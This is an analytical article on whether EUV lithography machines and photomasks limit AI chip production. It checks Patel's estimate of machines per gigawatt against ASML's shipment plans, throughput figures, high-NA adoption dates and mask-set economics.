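An EUV machine makes its light from tin. A nozzle fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber, each thinner than a human hair. In the version Patel describes, a laser hits every droplet three times. The first two pulses spread the tin into the right shape, and a much stronger third pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. A curved mirror collects this light and sends it into the rest of the machine.

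An ordinary mirror would absorb nearly all of it. EUV mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, and each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light. One pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, roughly half the wavelength. Light that reflects one pair deeper therefore travels about one full wavelength further, so its waves line up with those from above and the weak reflections add together. Even so, a mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. The light bounces off roughly a dozen surfaces on its way to the wafer, including the mask, so the share that arrives is about

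0.7¹² ≈ 1.4%.

The machine therefore needs a very powerful source, and a stronger source directly shortens the time each wafer takes.

The mask and the wafer sit on separate moving stages. The optics illuminate only a narrow strip of the mask at a time, so the mask slides through the light while the wafer slides the opposite way beneath it. Because the optics shrink the pattern fourfold, the mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer. Each scan prints one field, up to the reticle limit in size, and covering a wafer takes dozens of scans. An EUV pass is one exposure of the whole wafer.

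At its rated speed, ASML's best current low-NA machine spends less than 16 seconds on each wafer. Patel says two layers of the chip can be misaligned by at most about 3 nm. Errors from different parts of the machine add up, so most parts have to hold their position to within 1 nm.

### Why ASML cannot quickly build more

An EUV machine has four main units. ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source in San Diego, the mask stage comes from Connecticut, the wafer stage comes from Europe, and the German company Zeiss makes the optics. Patel counts about 18 mirrors in each machine, so building 65 machines a year takes nearly 1,200 mirrors. A small error in a mirror's curve or in one of its layers can spoil the image. Patel calls the production "quite artisanal" and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work. Their skills are so specialised that Zeiss cannot simply hire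 more.

ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies the pieces to the customer on several planes, and reassembles and retests it in the customer's fab. This takes many months. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) gives a lead time of more than a year from order to delivery.

Equipment makers, like TSMC, remember earlier busts, and their caution has also kept output down. Patel argues that each company in the chain plans for somewhat less demand than its customer expects, so Zeiss prepares for far fewer machines than the AI companies would like.

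In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, denied that the company's suppliers, including Zeiss, were the limiting factor, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). He had reason to reassure investors, but ASML's output supports his claim so far. The company expects to ship about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, almost 50% more than in 2025, and it could hardly do that if Zeiss were already at its limit. Zeiss does affect which models ASML can build. ASML expects to stop making its older NXE:3600D around the end of 2026 because the optics for it will run out, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

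ASML also has enough floor space for now. Fouquet said in July that the company could reach about 110 machines a year in its existing clean rooms, and that the question was how fast it could reach that rate. ASML is now trying to shorten the time each machine spends in those rooms. It has also begun building a second site in Eindhoven, but CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) puts completion of the first phase in 2029.

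### How many machines ASML plans to make

ASML has repeatedly raised its plans since Patel made his forecast. In April, ASML (2026) expected at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. By July, ASML (2026) was planning for about 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was studying a further 30% increase for 2028.

| Year | Patel, March 2026 | ASML, April 2026 | ASML, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
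| 2026 | 70 | at least 60 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | at least 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | – | about 110, under study |
| 2030 | just over 100 | – | – |

Patel thought that ASML would make just over 100 machines a year by 2030 even under "very aggressive" expansion. If its July plans work out, ASML will pass that number in 2028. In October it was considering making perhaps a dozen more machines in 2028, according to Khaleej Times.

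ASML nevertheless said in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, although Fouquet had told shareholders in April that the company would avoid becoming the industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* reports that the TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar estimated in the summer that TSMC would get 38 of 88 EUV machines in 2027 and would want about 45. But TSMC said in July that it did not expect equipment to hold back its expansion.

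Chipmakers may be ordering more machines than they need, as their own customers tend to do with wafers. But ASML now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is also holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030, partly to keep early buyers from taking all the machines. Orders backed by large deposits are better evidence of demand than forecasts, though chipmakers could still be wrong about how many chips AI companies will buy.

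### From a gigawatt to a number of machines

Patel starts with the wafers needed to fill one gigawatt of data centres with Nvidia's Rubin systems. He says a 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes, out of about 70 lithography layers, and all the wafers together need about 2 million passes. The figure for DRAM, the type of memory chip in HBM stacks, can be calculated from these numbers.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes per gigawatt |
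|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | 20 at most | 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

Memory accounts for about 40% of the passes, because a gigawatt needs three times as many DRAM wafers as 3 nm wafers.

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes

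75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 passes.

A gigawatt therefore needs

2,000,000 / 591,000 ≈ 3.4 machines.

Patel says that producing a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes three and a half EUV machines. He counts 250 to 300 machines already in fabs and adds 70 for 2026, 80 for 2027 and gradually more up to 100 for 2030, which gives about 700. That would be enough for 200 gigawatts a year if every EUV machine in the world worked on AI chips. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that output.

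EUV machines cost little compared with the data centres they make possible. ASML earned $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each. The three and a half machines needed to make the chips for a gigawatt of AI data centres therefore cost less than $1 billion, while Patel puts the cost of the data centres at about $50 billion. AI companies could easily afford to pay more for EUV machines, but ASML will not build many more within a year or two, even at higher prices.

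### Real throughput and rated throughput

ASML rates its NXE:3800E at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. At that speed, a gigawatt would need 1.1 machines, and 700 machines could supply about 635 gigawatts a year.

The difference probably comes largely from the amount of light each wafer needs. ASML's ratings assume a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a photon from a DUV machine, so the same dose of EUV light contains far fewer photons. If too few of them happen to land on a spot, the resist there does not develop properly and the chip may have a defect. Foundries can use a higher dose to reduce these random defects, but the wafer then has to move through the light more slowly.

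The older NXE:3600D is rated at about 160 wafers an hour, or 22.5 seconds per wafer. If loading and moving the wafer take 6 of those seconds, exposure takes the other 16.5. At a dose of 80 millijoules, exposure takes 44 seconds and output falls to about 72 wafers an hour. The same dose reduces the 3800E's output to about 113. The 6 seconds and the dose are both assumptions, but the calculation shows that a machine can be working properly and still run far below its rating.

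TSMC's output allows a rough check on Patel's figure of 75 passes an hour. TSMC's revenue implies 360,000 leading-edge wafers a month, which at 20 EUV passes each would require about 86 million passes a year. If TSMC owns half of the 250 to 300 machines in Patel's count, each machine makes about 630,000 passes a year, or 80 an hour at 90% uptime. The wafer count and TSMC's share of the machines are both uncertain, and 5 nm wafers need fewer than 20 passes. The true average could easily be 60 or 100 but is unlikely to be near 230, so Patel's figure looks reasonable for the machines in fabs today.

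It is probably too low for 2030, because new machines are faster. Patel said he left out such improvements to keep the calculation simple.

### Faster models and upgrades

ASML plans to ship about 30% more low-NA machines in 2027, but Dassen said in July that these would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 shipments, according to Benzinga. The 2026 shipments are a mix of the 3600D and the 3800E. The 2027 shipments will be a mix of the 3800E and a new model, the 3800F, which can process 260 wafers an hour.

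ASML does not publish how many of each model it ships, but a plausible mixture gives the right result. If one machine in five is a 3600D in 2026, the average rating is 216 wafers an hour. If one in three is a 3800F in 2027, the average is 240. Capacity then grows by

1.3 × 240 / 216 ≈ 1.44,

or about 44%. Much the same happened in 2025, when ASML expected its advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 from roughly the same number of machines, according to AllMind's *ASML Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

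Chipmakers can also speed up machines they already own. ASML raised the rating of the 3800E from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in early 2026. Many upgrades are mostly software, as ASML (2026) explained in July, so the fab loses little production time and output rises at once. A 5% improvement across 300 machines would add as much output as 15 extra machines, nearly as many as ASML sold in the third quarter of 2026. Not every model can take every upgrade, so the actual gain is likely to be smaller.

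ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, about twice the power Patel gives for current sources. ASML expects its low-NA machines to process 330 wafers an hour with the new source in 2031.

Fabs will not get the full benefit of these improvements. Tom's Hardware points out that the gain depends on how many exposures a wafer needs and on the rest of the equipment. DUV machines also print about 50 layers of a 3 nm wafer. ASML plans to raise its output of immersion DUV machines by 30% in 2027 as well, from about 130 in 2026, and is studying a further 30% increase for 2028.

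### A revised ceiling

If ASML ships 65 low-NA machines in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 110 in each of the following three years, it would add 480 machines to the roughly 275 already in use. If the old machines continue at 75 passes an hour and the new ones average 115, the world's fabs could make about 600 million EUV passes a year by the end of 2030. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, that would be enough for about 300 gigawatts a year, 50% more than Patel's figure.

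Almost all of this increase comes from faster machines. With 755 machines at Patel's 75 wafers an hour, the ceiling would be only about 220 gigawatts.

The number of passes per gigawatt will probably rise too. ASML says its logic and memory customers are both using more lithography on each wafer, and DRAM makers are replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures. According to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML expects the number of EUV layers in DRAM to keep rising. Each extra EUV layer in DRAM adds 170,000 passes per gigawatt, three times as many as an extra layer in 3 nm logic. If DRAM went from 5 layers to 7 and logic from 20 to 25, a gigawatt would need 2.6 million passes, and the ceiling would fall from 300 to about 230 gigawatts.

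| Scenario for the end of 2030 | GW a year, all EUV capacity for AI | GW a year, half for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 200 | 100 |
| ASML's plans and faster machines | 300 | 150 |
| The same, with more EUV layers | 230 | 115 |
| 700 machines at 230 wafers an hour | 635 | 320 |

Patel's count of 55,000 wafers at 3 nm is harder to assess because he does not break it down. At 47 usable dies per wafer, that many wafers would yield about 1.3 million Rubin GPUs. A gigawatt would then provide less than 800 watts per GPU, but a Rubin GPU alone draws more than that. Patel must therefore be including many other chips or assuming far fewer usable dies, or his count is too high. Nvidia does make other chips at 3 nm, including processors and network switches. If the correct count were 40,000 wafers, a gigawatt would need 1.7 million passes, and the 300 gigawatts would rise to about 350.

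AI will not get all of this capacity, since phones, PCs and ordinary servers need EUV too. Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026. At 3.4 machines per gigawatt, that would occupy about 68 machines, or a quarter of those installed. AI data centres in other countries would occupy more. Patel also says that phone and PC makers have almost no more capacity to give up, which is hard to reconcile with such a low share for AI. Chipmakers could probably move more production to AI if AI companies outbid everyone else, but this would make phones and computers scarcer or more expensive.

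If AI's share in 2030 is between a quarter and a half, the ceiling is roughly 60 to 150 gigawatts a year. That is three to seven times Patel's American figure for 2026, so EUV machines leave room for much growth. The margin is much smaller in the next two years. If TSMC falls seven machines short in 2027, as Sankar estimated, the lost passes, at Patel's speed, would be enough to make the logic chips for about 3.4 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year.

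Gigawatts are also an imperfect measure of computing power. EUV machines limit the number of wafers, but the computing each wafer provides depends on chip design. If a new chip does the same work with half the electricity, the same number of wafers will provide as much computing with half as many gigawatts. If it does twice the work with the same electricity, computing doubles while the gigawatts stay the same. Patel estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell runs some large AI models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper under certain conditions, although both use the same process node. A Blackwell GPU has two dies to Hopper's one, so the gain per die is about tenfold. A limit on gigawatts therefore does not directly determine how many AI systems can run.

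### When high-NA machines will matter

High-NA machines print finer patterns, so one exposure can replace several. According to ASML, some chipmakers have reported cutting the number of EUV masks for the same pattern from three to one, and the number of process steps from about 100 to 10. Each layer a chipmaker moves to high-NA in this way frees three passes on its low-NA machines. A high-NA machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a low-NA one by most press accounts.

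| Chipmaker | High-NA machines in volume production |
|---|---|
| Intel | In use for some 18A layers; planned for 14A in 2028 |
| Samsung | DRAM in 2028, logic later |
| SK Hynix | 2028 |
| Micron | Machines ordered, no production date |
| TSMC | From 2030 |

Intel has put more than a million wafers through high-NA machines. The previous October, ASML (2025) reported 300,000 for all customers combined. Intel's figure includes wafers for testing and development, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Jumps Premarket As Intel Takes Early Lead*, so it is not a count of wafers sold. Intel can still make the 18A layers in question on low-NA machines, because it has qualified them for both types.

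Memory makers can start using high-NA machines more easily because their chips are small, Fouquet says in The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*. A high-NA machine prints about 429 mm² at once, half the usual field. An 800 mm² accelerator die does not fit, so the foundry has to print it in two parts and join them precisely. Engadget's *Samsung and TSMC hope AMSL's new machines will help* says that this stitching adds cost and complexity, which larger masks could remove from about 2033.

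TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI accelerators, still said in July 2026 that high-NA machines were too expensive, and committed to them only in September. High-NA machines will therefore probably do little for accelerator dies before 2030. They could help with memory from 2028, when Samsung and SK Hynix plan to start using them and can move some DRAM layers off low-NA machines.

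## What photomasks cost and whether they limit volume

Every lithography machine prints from photomasks, and a chip cannot go into production until its mask set is ready. Some estimates put the price of a set for a 3 nm chip near $40 million. A foundry prints many thousands of wafers from each mask, so the high price mainly hurts companies that want only a few chips. This reuse also makes mask-making less of a limit on the number of AI chips, even though few companies can make the most difficult masks and those companies depend on a handful of equipment suppliers.

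### How a mask is made and who supplies the tools

Mask-making starts with the design file, to which software applies optical proximity correction and adds assist features, lines too thin to print that help the neighbouring shapes print sharply. For the most critical layers, mask makers increasingly use inverse lithography, in which software calculates the mask from the pattern they want on the wafer. These masks have many curved shapes, while older masks had only straight edges. In a survey covering the year to June 2017, this data preparation took more than 21 hours on average for masks at 7 to 10 nm, and errors at this stage were the largest cause of mask returns, at 28%, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends*.

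A photomask is made from a plate called a blank. A DUV blank is glass with a thin opaque film. An EUV blank has the same kind of layered mirror as the machine's optics, covered by a layer that absorbs EUV light. A tiny bump beneath the mirror layers can spoil the image, and mask makers cannot remove it. They can only shift the pattern until the absorbing layer covers the bump, which works if the blank has very few defects. Kasprowicz's *EUV Mask Technology and Economics* reports that by early 2016 Hoya had made a blank with no detectable defects of 23 nm or more in the pattern area. Hoya and AGC, both Japanese, are the main suppliers of EUV blanks.

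The mask maker coats the blank with resist and draws the pattern with electrons. Older electron-beam writers expose one small shape at a time, so complicated patterns take much longer than simple ones. Multi-beam writers sweep about 260,000 fine beams across the plate and take roughly the same time for any pattern. These machines averaged 12.14 hours per mask, according to TMCnet (2020). In a later survey, 95% of specialists agreed that EUV masks require multi-beam writers (Fujimura and Willis, 2024, *12th eBeam initiative survey reports semiconductor industry*). The leading suppliers are IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan (MarketPublishers, *Global Electron Beam Lithography Equipment and Mask Writers Market Growth 2026-2032*). Intel bought IMS in 2015 and sold 10% of it to TSMC in 2023.

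Next, the mask maker develops the resist and etches the pattern into the absorber, often with a machine from Applied Materials. The mask maker then inspects the finished pattern. DUV light or electrons can find many defects, but EUV light shows most reliably which ones will print. In 2017 Kasprowicz still described EUV inspection machines for patterned masks as "missing in action". The Japanese company Lasertec launched one in 2019 and had no competitor for years. The specialists surveyed by Fujimura and Willis expected mask makers to inspect 63% of EUV masks with EUV light by 2026, up from 30% in 2023.

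Mask makers can fix many of the defects they find. Zeiss sells machines that do this with an electron beam and a reactive chemical, and Bruker sells machines that use a diamond tip, as Semiconductor Engineering explained in 2022. The final step is to mount the protective film, called the pellicle. Dust on the pellicle is out of focus, so it does not print. ASML developed the first EUV pellicles for volume production and licensed the business to Mitsui Chemicals.

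TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge masks in their own mask shops. Merchant mask makers sell to any customer but mostly serve older nodes. The largest are Photronics in the United States and DNP and Toppan in Japan. Toppan renamed its mask business Tekscend in 2024.

Christopher Progler, the chief technology officer of Photronics, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?* that more merchant suppliers would bring down the price of EUV masks. His company would benefit, but there is a precedent in the 45 nm mask set, which cost over $1 million when that node was new and now costs far less. Competition probably explains only part of that fall, since equipment also gets cheaper to use once its owner has written it off.

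### Mask-set prices by node

Two sets of figures circulate widely. Baas's *Photomasks* quotes estimates that Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, gave in November 2016. The other set is from SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, from mid-2022.

| Node | AMD, 2016 | SemiAnalysis, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | – | hundreds of thousands of dollars |
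| 28 nm | $2 million | over $1 million |
| 16/14 nm | $4 million | – |
| 7 nm | $8–10 million | over $10 million |
| 3 nm | – | towards $40 million |

The two sets of estimates differ less than they seem to. SemiAnalysis gives only lower limits for 28 nm and 7 nm, so its "over $1 million" is consistent with a price of $2 million. The 28 nm node was also six years older when the second estimate was made, and mask prices fall as a node ages. Papermaster's 7 nm figure was a forecast, because volume production only began in 2018. The price also depends on the chip, since a large processor with many layers of wiring needs more masks than a simple one.

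The $40 million figure was also a forecast, and it may be high. In 2025 the lithographer Harry Levinson used a range of $10–20 million for a highly complex logic chip, but he didn't name a node.

EUV has pushed mask prices in two directions. Before it arrived, multiple patterning had driven some designs above 100 masks, according to Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask software company D2S, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. One EUV mask can replace two or three DUV masks, but it costs far more. In his 2017 cost model for a 7 nm chip, Kasprowicz, who worked at Photronics, assumed these prices:

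- $500,000 for an EUV mask
- $165,000 for an immersion DUV mask
- $65,000 for a mask for older DUV machines that work without water

A design with 50 immersion masks and 30 of the cheapest kind would then cost

50 × $165,000 + 30 × $65,000 ≈ $10.2 million.

If ten EUV masks replace 30 of the immersion masks, the set shrinks from 80 masks to 60, but the total stays almost the same:

10 × $500,000 + 20 × $165,000 + 30 × $65,000 ≈ $10.3 million.

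The foundry still gains, because each wafer needs fewer exposures and fewer related steps. Kasprowicz calculated that switching to EUV could save about 14% of the lithography cost over a run of 5,000 wafers.

The 3 nm estimate can be checked against the same prices. A set with 20 EUV masks, 30 immersion masks and 20 of the cheapest kind would cost about $16 million, which is within Levinson's range. For the set to cost $40 million, each EUV mask would have to cost about $1.7 million. Newer EUV masks are harder to make than those of 2017, and foundries may add a large margin, so a price well above $16 million is plausible. The calculations below use $40 million because it is the least favourable case.

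### What masks add to the cost of a chip

The mask cost per chip is the price of the set divided by the number of chips the company makes from it.

| Chips made | $2 million set | $10 million set | $40 million set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 100,000 | $20 | $100 | $400 |
| 1,000,000 | $2 | $10 | $40 |

In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a Blackwell GPU would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At a price of $35,000, the cost of a $40 million mask set equals 11% of the revenue from 10,000 chips but about 0.1% of the revenue from a million.

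Wafers overtake masks as a cost quite early in production. At $30,000 per wafer, the price IBS expected at 2 nm, about 1,330 wafers cost as much as a $40 million mask set. At 47 usable dies per wafer, that is about 63,000 large dies, far fewer than a successful accelerator sells.

The cost of masks relative to design is less clear, because estimates of design cost vary widely. IBS estimates that a large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, so a $40 million mask set would add less than 6%. Kasprowicz cites a similar estimate from the research firm Gartner, in which a $15 million mask set was about 2.5% of the total. Levinson, borrowing a colleague's comparison, calls masks "just a tax on bringing the product to market".

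SemiAnalysis thinks large consultancies' estimates of chip design costs are far too high. It worked with several start-ups that had developed chips on TSMC's 7 nm process for $50–75 million, including software, design and tape-out. A mask set of just over $10 million would be about 13 to 20% of that. Masks therefore make up a much larger share of development costs for a small company that designs cheaply than for a large one.

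Levinson gives military chips as an extreme example of low volume, noting that there are only 19 B-2 bombers in the world. If a new chip for that fleet needed a $40 million mask set, the masks would cost over $2 million per aircraft, before spares.

Companies can lower this barrier. Fujimura says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change* that an AI chip start-up looking for investors would first prove its design at a cheaper node without EUV. Foundries also let several customers share one set of masks for prototypes, with each design using part of the exposure field. Sharing works less well for a full-size accelerator, because its die fills nearly the whole field. SemiAnalysis expected some companies to abandon fully independent designs and work with established designers such as Broadcom and Marvell.

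High mask prices therefore reduce the number of different accelerators that reach the market and favour companies that can sell many copies of one design. They give Nvidia almost no reason to make fewer copies of a GPU that sells well. They may even encourage longer production runs, since each extra chip lowers the average cost.

### Writing time and wear

A mask could still limit volume if it wore out quickly or if mask shops could not replace it in time. One EUV mask in constant use could print as many wafers as its machine can expose, about 591,000 a year at Patel's speed. If every layer had one such mask, a single mask set could serve

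591,000 × 47 ≈ 28 million large dies,

or enough for about 14 million Rubin GPUs, assuming that both dies in the GPU use the same masks. By Patel's count of 55,000 wafers at 3 nm per gigawatt, it could supply more than ten gigawatts of AI data centres.

No fab can use a mask continuously. Ezequiel Russell, who heads mask technology at the memory maker Micron, says that his company's EUV masks need frequent cleaning, so it keeps duplicates to keep its machines running. Cleaning also shortens a mask's life, so EUV masks are a recurring cost. DUV masks last much longer.

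Chipmakers do not publish how many wafers an EUV mask can print, but even a very short life would not change the result much. If the foundry had to replace the whole set every 10,000 wafers, making 591,000 wafers would take 59 sets, which would cost about $2.4 billion. That is $85 per die, or $170 for a two-die Rubin GPU, about 0.5% of a $35,000 price.

Mask shops could also write that many replacements. At 12.14 hours per mask and 90% uptime, one multi-beam writer produces about 650 masks a year. TMCnet gives a yield of 91% for EUV masks in 2020, so about 590 of those would be usable. The 59 sets contain 1,180 EUV masks, which two writers could make in about a year. Newer masks have finer patterns that may take longer to write, and mask shops also need inspection and repair capacity, but only a severe shortage of writers would hold back a product of this size.

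Pellicles have a larger effect on output because they absorb light. EUV light crosses the pellicle on the way to the mask and again on the way back, so a film that lets through 90% of the light on each pass leaves only 81%. According to Russell, the polysilicon pellicles in use in 2025 also reflected unwanted DUV light, and the filter that blocks it reduced throughput by another 20%.

At a dose that limits it to 72 wafers an hour, an EUV machine exposes each wafer for about 44 seconds. A pellicle that cuts the light by 19% lengthens the exposure to about 54 seconds and lowers output to 60 wafers an hour. The filter reduces output further to 48, a third less than without the pellicle. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour may already include some of this loss, so subtracting the full loss from his estimate of EUV capacity could count part of it twice.

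Micron avoids the loss by not using pellicles. Memory chips contain spare cells, so they can tolerate some defects. Printing a large accelerator without a pellicle is riskier because its die fills almost the entire field, so a single particle on the mask can damage every die on every wafer until someone notices. If the field held eight small dies, the same particle would damage only one die in eight. Levinson therefore expects the maker of an 800 mm² GPU to want a pellicle.

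Pellicles made of carbon nanotubes let through more light and should not need the filter. In 2025 they lasted fewer than 10,000 wafers, or under six days at 75 wafers an hour. They could also shatter inside the machine, and Russell knew of no chipmaker that used them in volume production. A durable version would let fabs that now use polysilicon pellicles expose more wafers on the same EUV machines. The pellicle is therefore the part of the mask most likely to affect how many AI chips a fab can make.

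### Delays when a design has an error

Mask turnaround matters most when a chip is new. In the 2017 survey, masks for critical layers at 7 to 10 nm took an average of almost 12 days to make. In 2022, 70% of specialists expected EUV masks to take longer to make than the best immersion masks in 2024, according to Semiconductor Digest. The delay is much shorter than the sum of the individual times, because a mask shop works on many masks at once and the foundry needs those for the first layers before the rest. It is also short compared with the three months or more that a wafer spends in a leading-edge fab.

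A design error is more serious, because engineers usually find it only when the first finished chips come back. SemiAnalysis estimates that each revision adds a delay of a few months. Intel's Ice Lake server processor needed six revisions. Its first chips ran in December 2018, and Intel launched it in April 2021. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, was on its twelfth version in mid-2022, two years after its first chips ran. Nvidia, which simulates its designs thoroughly, often gets from first chips to launch in less than a year.

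AI accelerators have had such problems too. In August 2024 Nvidia said it had changed a mask for its Blackwell GPU to improve yield, and it scheduled the production ramp for the quarter that ended in January 2025.

A delay of this kind costs more than the new masks, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of accelerators. Blackwell and the older Hopper share a node, so Nvidia could keep ordering Hopper wafers while it corrected Blackwell. The number of accelerator wafers would then have stayed about the same, but they would have provided less computing power because Hopper is slower. If a new chip uses a different node from the older one, the foundry has to find another customer for the reserved capacity, which should not be difficult during a shortage. A start-up with only one product has nothing to sell during such a delay, and SemiAnalysis warns that this can ruin the company.

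Progler says many customers now worry more about how fast they get their masks than about the price, which is reasonable given how much a late product costs them.

### Shortages of blanks, inspection tools and older masks

Inspection and repair now limit mask-making more than any other stage, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, because multi-beam writers have eased the earlier problem of slow writing. Curved patterns make inspection harder. A machine that reports every deviation from the design finds many that do not matter, so mask makers are trying to identify only the flaws that will print on the wafer, according to the same publication's *Curvilinear Masks Push The Limits Of Inspection And Metrology*.

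Progler adds that each EUV mask inspection costs a lot because the machines are very expensive and there are few masks to spread that expense over. The small market also gives other companies little reason to develop competing machines. With so few suppliers, a fire at a factory that makes mask blanks or a long breakdown of inspection machines could seriously disrupt mask production.

A mask shortage would affect new designs first, because each one needs a full set of masks. Chips already in production need only replacement masks, which a foundry could prioritize. Output of existing accelerators would fall only if the shortage lasted longer than the existing masks and their duplicates. Chipmakers do not publish mask lifetimes or stocks, so how long that would take is unknown.

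Production figures also suggest that mask capacity is large compared with the needs of AI. In 2022 Michael Archuletta of Bruker said that older nodes made up 88% of mask demand and gave a figure of over 450,000 masks, which may cover all masks or only those for older nodes. This implies about 54,000 to 61,000 masks a year for newer nodes, or roughly 700 to 800 full sets at 75 masks per set. Some of these masks were replacements or were used to make test chips, so the number of new products was lower. Even so, AI accelerators must have needed only a small part of the total, because even large designers usually introduce only one or two a year.

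The clearest mask shortage in recent years affected old technology. Semiconductor Engineering reported that prices and delivery times rose in 2022 for masks at 28 nm and above. Mask shops were using machines so old that some suppliers no longer had parts for them. Toppan estimated that the industry might need to spend $1–2 billion on new equipment over ten years.

The prices of these masks were too low to pay for that. A new production line for 65 nm masks would cost $65 million, according to Toppan. Depreciation and maintenance would add $3,500 to the cost of each mask, and other costs would bring the total above $6,000. With a normal profit added, the price would be much higher than customers were paying. Levinson described the same problem in 2025. A $20 million replacement tool, written off over five years, adds about $500 to costs for every hour it runs.

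AI servers contain many chips made at these nodes, such as those that regulate power. A mask shortage could delay a new version of one of these chips, and a missing power chip can delay a server just as a missing GPU can. But the manufacturer could usually keep making the existing version, because it already has the masks and DUV masks last a long time. The 2022 shortage is therefore poor evidence that masks limit the supply of accelerators.

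People in the industry do not describe masks as a limit on leading-edge production either. In the 2026 discussion in Semiconductor Engineering, Levinson said that mask costs were not yet high enough to make all chipmakers skip the next node. Glen Scheid, a manager at Micron, said that masks are rarely the only reason for deciding against something. These statements are more convincing because mask specialists have good reason to stress the importance of their field.

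On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, the analyst Laura Chen asked which bottlenecks might hold back AI. According to the transcript by 张, she mentioned electricity, financing, HBM, packaging, the base material for packages, and lasers for networking, but not masks.

### High-NA machines and larger masks

High-NA EUV machines will make masks more important for large AI dies because these machines can print only half the usual field at once. This limit comes from the way EUV masks reflect light. The incoming beam has to strike the mask at a slight angle so that the reflected beam can leave in a different direction. A larger numerical aperture widens both beams. If the optics still shrank the pattern fourfold at an aperture of 0.55, the beams would overlap and the mask's absorber would cast stronger shadows.

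ASML and Zeiss solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other. A standard mask has a usable area of 104 by 132 mm, which a low-NA machine shrinks to 26 by 33 mm and a high-NA machine to 26 by 16.5 mm.

Stitching an 800 mm² die therefore takes two masks for each high-NA layer, which weakens one of the main advantages of high-NA. One high-NA mask can replace three low-NA masks for a small die, but a full-size die needs two high-NA masks to replace the same three.

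Inspection also gets harder. To check how a mask will print, mask makers use a machine that imitates the optics of the lithography machine. At the seam, two masks form the image on the wafer, but no such machine can load two, according to Germain Fenger of the design-software company Synopsys. If both masks have a defect there, the mask maker has no good way to test whether a repair worked.

Mask writing may also become slower, because high-NA needs very small assist features. In the 2025 survey, 40% of specialists thought these would have to be 15 nm or less on the mask, up from 29% the year before, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *eBeam Initiative Survey predicts continued growth in photomask market*. Fujimura says resists that allow fast writing cannot reliably form shapes that small. A slower resist and two masks per layer could make writing time a problem again.

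Designers can avoid stitching by using smaller dies and joining them in the package. They can also arrange a large chip so that no critical circuits cross the seam. Intel, which uses standard masks in its high-NA machines, lets customers choose between careful layout and stitching, according to ASML (2026).

A larger mask would remove the problem. A 6-by-12-inch mask, which the industry calls a 12-inch mask, has room for both halves of the pattern, so the machine can print the full 26 by 33 mm field in one scan, as Tom's Hardware explains. ASML expects the larger mask to raise the productivity of high-NA machines by about 40%, according to Braun's *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*.

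TSMC's plans for high-NA changed quickly in 2026. In April a senior executive said that the company had no plans to buy the machines, because of their price and because its existing EUV machines were good enough, according to TechNode (2026). The commitment in September was a major shift after years of playing down the technology's near-term value, as van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, notes. TSMC (2026) gives three dates in its announcement with ASML:

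- In 2030, TSMC will start using high-NA machines in volume production, with standard 6-inch masks.
- By 2031, the industry should have a pilot line for 12-inch masks.
- By 2033, high-NA machines that use 12-inch masks should be ready for production at advanced nodes.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, confirmed the 2030 date for high-NA machines in October and said that they would by then be mature and cheap enough for volume production, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／High-NA規劃2030年導入 魏哲家：晚於對手不構成劣勢*. He also mentioned 12-inch masks in connection with 2031, which the announcement gives as the target for the pilot line, not for production. Huang (2026), in *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers on the*, describes the dates the same way. TSMC will most likely use its first high-NA layers at the A10 or A11 node, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA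 EUV lithography in 2030*.

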